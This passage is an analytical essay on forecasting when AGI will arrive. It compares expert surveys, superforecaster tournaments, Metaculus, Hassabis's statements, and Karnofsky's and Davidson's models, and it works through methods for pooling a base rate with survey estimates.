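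The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Their employees may expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of them also think that, by the same year, AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs. The staff may expect this because they see new systems before anyone else does, or because people who believe in rapid progress apply to work there.

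### All tasks and all occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the forecast dates for these two milestones were 56 years apart in the latest survey and 104 years apart in 2022. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to build AI that does everything better and then "sit on that for several generations".

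Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap but suggested several explanations. They had told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, and some may have ignored the instruction to disregard whether anyone would use the machines.

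Thinking about a surgeon may correct a careless guess about "every task", but it may also make people dwell on the hardest cases. Until someone separates these effects, there is no good reason to treat either 2042 or 2098 as the researchers' real opinion and the other as a mistake.

A smaller change of wording, asking for a probability instead of a date, also changed the forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which AI would have a given chance of being able to do all tasks, and the other half for the chance that it could do so by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the same effect in the original answers. The median respondent asked for a date put a 50% chance 20 years away, but the median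 respondent asked about a point 20 years away gave only a 30% chance.

Adamczewski combined researchers' answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also used medians instead of averages, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. He found that people report the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, which makes researchers sound more optimistic than they were. A single date also doesn't show how much they disagreed, since a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter more than 60%.

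Even the survey wording that produces later dates gives little support to the argument from past failure. Researchers asked that way put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every occupation by 2098. Davidson's central forecast is only a 20% chance of AGI, an easier goal, by 2100.

### How the date can move earlier without AGI

AGI did not arrive between 2016 and the end of 2024, but the date surveyed researchers gave for AI that can do all tasks moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. In Davidson's model, eight years of failure to develop AGI would have moved the median date 16 years later.

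Moving the date earlier can still be rational, because people learn more in a year than whether AGI has arrived. A researcher in 2022 might think there is a 30% chance that current methods are enough for AGI. She gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year if they are enough and a 1% chance if they are not. These estimates put her median date for AGI at 2063.

A year then passes without AGI. This slightly favours "not enough", and if she had learned nothing else, her median would move to 2065. But that year she also sees AI systems do things that were four times as likely if today's methods are enough as if they are not. This evidence outweighs the year without AGI, so her probability for "enough" rises to 62% and her median moves to 2045.

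We can be less sure that the real respondents reasoned this well. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had learned enough from new systems to change their overall forecast that much, their forecasts for specific tasks should arguably have changed more. They may have been reacting partly to the excitement that followed ChatGPT, or they may have changed their minds about general ability, which a list of separate tasks measures badly.

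The forecast date for all tasks has moved earlier three times in a row, which is weak evidence that researchers react too slowly to new information. If someone expects that next year she will think AGI by 2050 is more likely, she should raise her estimate now, so the direction of rational revisions should be unpredictable. The evidence is weak because real surprises can also come in a row.

### Whether researchers think today's methods are enough

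In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that scaling up current approaches, which means using the same methods with more data and computation, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The panel asked about a method, not about timing, though people often quote this result as if most researchers thought AGI was far off. In a later survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Just over half, 52.4%, thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years (22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five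 years). At least 18% must therefore have held both views. Only 3.9% thought nobody could build it.

The sample is small, and Cybernews used a looser definition than AI Impacts did, requiring AI to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The percentages could easily be wrong by ten points. Still, the figure for "cannot be built" is so low that evidently few respondents accept the impossibility version of the argument.

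### Forecasters who start from base rates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, compares experts with superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters are not specialists in the subject. They typically start with how often similar things have happened and then adjust for the details of the case.

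In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters and of developments that might lead to them. Participants wrote down their reasons, worked in teams and earned rewards for persuading one another. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The median superforecaster put the chance at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about the risks of AI.

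In a follow-up project published in 2024, the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The two groups mostly agreed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything else. Their reasoning is a broader form of the argument from past failure, since it relies on the record of technology and society in general instead of AI alone.

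The institute also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. In June 2026 the institute published new forecasts for AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

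The condition excludes every future in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 assuming it arrives by 2100, her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only 80% × 50% = 40%. That probability reaches 50% sometime after 2050. AI Impacts did not impose this condition, so its 2042 and the institute's 2050 are further apart than they look.

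The demanding definition also pushes the date later, because a system that matched the average professional in every office job, but not the best tenth, would not count. On this definition, superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, although people usually consider superforecasters more cautious.

A forecast of a panel's answers can be mistaken for a forecast of AI progress. In 2025 the institute asked its experts what share of panellists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. The average answer for the description with the fastest progress was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. The two quantities can differ widely, because someone might be sure that progress will be moderate and also sure that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according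 to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

### How accurate both groups have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast for AGI in 2050, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. AI progressed much faster than either group had expected.

The most striking case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough of its problems for a gold medal. In 2022, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach this level by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. The table adds three standard tests of AI and shows the probability each group gave to the range in which the best score fell.

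| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The last column shows the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence. All four results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would.

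These results are a reason to trust experts more than superforecasters about what AI will soon be able to do. They are a weaker reason to trust experts about AGI, because AGI requires more than success at mathematics and reading tests. They also count against applying a base rate mechanically to a fast-changing subject. In 2022, people who worked with the systems had better information than other forecasters, who could still reasonably think that difficult benchmarks usually take many years to solve.

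Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey also made forecasts about harder mathematics, estimating that it would be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

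In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But respondents to the 2016 survey overestimated how fast game playing and robotics would advance. How to correct the experts' dates therefore depends partly on which abilities a definition of AGI requires.

### Metaculus and Demis Hassabis

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. By late July 2026 it had moved to October 2032. The site combines its users' forecasts and scores them when the answer becomes known. Its combined forecasts have been well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, have happened about 70% of the time.

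That record consists mostly of questions with clear, near-term answers, so it is limited evidence about AGI. Metaculus also needs a checkable definition of AGI, such as passing a specified set of tests. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the target easier to reach than most people's idea of AGI, and the forecast dates earlier. Technology enthusiasts may also be more likely to take part.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI sooner still. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that it could arrive in two to three years. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* compares this with his earlier estimates of five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. The later end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months.

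Hassabis knows more about unreleased systems than almost any survey respondent, and he has named what he thinks is missing, including the ability to keep learning from experience and more reliable reasoning. He also runs a company that benefits if people believe him, and he has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments take AGI seriously. His estimate is one informed opinion, while the 2032 date on Metaculus combines about 1,900, though many of those forecasters have presumably read what people like Hassabis say.

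### Karnofsky's synthesis

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, combined the evidence on transformative AI. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His main sources included the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors and Davidson's model. The table gives his summary of these sources and his conclusion.

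| Source | By 2036 | Around 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers (2016) | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's model | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky combined the three sources without a formula. His estimate of two thirds for 2100 is higher than their simple average of 57%, so he effectively gave Davidson's model less weight than the others. That is reasonable, because Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were. Cotra's report, which Karnofsky found the most informative of the three, at least compared the computing power of AI systems with the brain's.

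He also thought that transformative AI this century was not so extraordinary an idea that it needed overwhelming evidence, partly because the last few centuries have already been extraordinary. Economic growth and technical change have been far faster than in almost all of human history, so it would be strange to predict that the near future will resemble the average past. A sceptic could point out that two centuries of rapid change have still not produced AGI, but this supports only the modest update that Davidson calculated.

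Karnofsky's reliance on the survey was the weakest part of his argument. The figures in the table come from the question about all tasks, but in the same survey the 50% date for all occupations was 2138. He noted that a minority of respondents had answered differently worded questions and given much later dates. If he had averaged the two wordings, the survey would have supported his conclusion much less.

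### Davidson's starting point

Davidson designed his model to produce a prior that would be combined with other evidence. He calls it an "outside view", a forecast based on similar cases rather than the details of the present one. He chose 2036 as his date partly so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 statement that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

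Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is equivalent to odds of 8 to 92. To get from there to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, a forecaster needs other evidence that is about 2.9 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. To get to 50%, she needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely. Evidence of slow progress would lower her estimate, and Davidson notes that someone who could measure how far away AGI is might have grounds for a very low probability. Robin Hanson's method was one attempt to measure this.

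A survey can be part of that evidence if researchers' answers correlate with when AGI will actually arrive. If researchers would be three times as likely to say "2042" if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 than if it were not, the survey alone would raise Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to about 21%.

### The RAND review

Sarma and colleagues at RAND reviewed the main methods of forecasting AGI and declined to combine them into one date. They recommend that governments use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues propose doing the same for AGI in the next few years. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should change the plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

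This advice works well for cheap preparations that are useful in many futures. It helps less when a government has to choose between costly measures. The government then needs some idea of which future is more likely, and a rough probability is better than none.

Sarma and colleagues also found that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are not very independent, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and the people who build the models all saw ChatGPT and read one another's forecasts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their forecasts separately and from different information.

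The review makes a mistake about the surveys when it contrasts "full automation of labor" with AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder to achieve, so the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is stranger than the review makes it seem. Language models wrote most of the review's first drafts, and the review reports that these drafts sometimes confused different concepts and needed correction.

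### Pooling two forecasts

The simplest way to combine a base rate with a survey is to average them. In a made-up example, a base rate of 10% for AGI in some period and a survey figure of 50% for the same period average to 30%.

Another way is to average the logarithms of the odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1/9, and a 50% chance is odds of 1. Their natural logarithms are −2.20 and 0, which average −1.10. This corresponds to odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

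The simple average suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two forecasts is right but cannot tell which. In 100 such situations, the base rate would be right in 50, and AGI would arrive in 5 of those. The survey would be right in the other 50, and AGI would arrive in 25 of those, for a total of 30. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if she sees both forecasts as imperfect readings of the same evidence and trusts that forecasters who give very low or very high probabilities mean them.

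Adamczewski gives an example of how much this trust matters. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, their simple average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a result that falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

He could not average the survey answers using log-odds, because for almost every year some respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100%. The odds are then zero or infinite, and a single such answer determines the whole average. He found that the simple average AI Impacts used for tasks gives roughly the same result as log-odds would if answers below 10% were raised to 10% and answers above 90% were lowered to 90%. AI Impacts therefore gave very little weight to how far answers fell below 10% or above 90%. He thought this was too little, since the researchers had been asked directly for their 10% and 90% dates.

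Either method requires two forecasts of the same thing. Averaging Davidson's figure for AGI with AI Impacts' figure for AI that can do every task, including plumbing and surgery, combines forecasts of an easier goal and a harder one.

### Counting the same failure twice

Survey respondents know that nobody has built AGI. A forecaster who lowers the respondents' 50% estimate because of seventy years of failure may therefore be counting that failure twice.

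In another example with invented figures, a person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the period, or odds of 1 to 4, before considering any failures. The failures so far have a likelihood ratio of 4/9, which lowers the odds to 1 to 9, or 10%, the base rate from the pooling example. The experts started from the same 20%, and they have also seen what recent systems can do.

If the experts took the failures into account, their evidence about recent systems must have raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. Their 50% then already includes everything in the base rate, so someone who trusts their judgment should accept it unadjusted. If they forgot about the failures completely, their evidence raised the odds only from 1:4 to 1:1. Multiplying those final odds by 4/9 to account for the failures gives 4:9, or 31%.

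So even if the experts had ignored the whole history of AI, the corrected figure would be slightly higher than the 30% from simple averaging and well above the 25% from averaging log-odds. Anyone who gives the two forecasts equal weight must have another reason to discount the experts, such as doubt that they can judge how much recent progress means for AGI.

An experiment could test how far researchers already take AI's past failures into account in their forecasts. AI Impacts assigns different question wordings to random groups, and it could ask one group to read a short history of AI's failures and of comparable projects before giving a date. If that group gave the same dates as the rest, the researchers had probably already taken the history into account. If its dates were much later, readers would have some reason to move the survey's dates later.

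### How much weight to give the experts

The main reason to trust AI researchers is that they know things a base rate leaves out. They have seen which problems were easy to solve and which were not, and the 2025 results suggest that this knowledge helped them forecast AI better than skilled generalists did. They have also changed their forecasts in response to events instead of repeating that AGI is twenty years away. The time they expected before AI could do all tasks fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

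One objection to expert surveys is that nobody has any practice at forecasting AGI, because it has never arrived. The respondents are experts in building AI systems, but the date also depends on investment, regulation and the supply of chips. People who expect AI to succeed may also be more likely to make it their career. In one survey, the answer moved by half a century when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks", so it cannot reflect a firm belief. Grace herself writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She still defends them, arguing that any policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that many informed guesses are usually better than one unstated guess.

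The table applies different weights to the invented 10% and 50%.

| Weight on the base rate | Simple average | Log-odds average | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 16% | Experts' dates hardly respond to evidence, or their shorter forecasts have been much too optimistic |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | No good evidence about which source is better |
| 25% | 40% | 37% | Experts have forecast AI's recent progress better than people using base rates |

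For purely cognitive abilities, the evidence from 2025 favours the last row. In their largest recent errors on mathematics and language, the experts underestimated progress, which is not what someone who distrusts them as too hopeful would predict. For AGI that includes physical work, the experts' record of forecasting robotics is a reason to give the base rate more weight.

The choice of question can matter more than any of these weights. In 2023, AI Impacts asked experts how likely AI was to be able to do all tasks within twenty years, and the median answer was 30%. When the question was about all occupations, the median was 2%. Davidson's model, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and seventy years of failure, gives AGI a 5% chance within twenty years. A reader who trusted the experts completely could therefore end up far above this base rate or below it, depending on which question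 she used.
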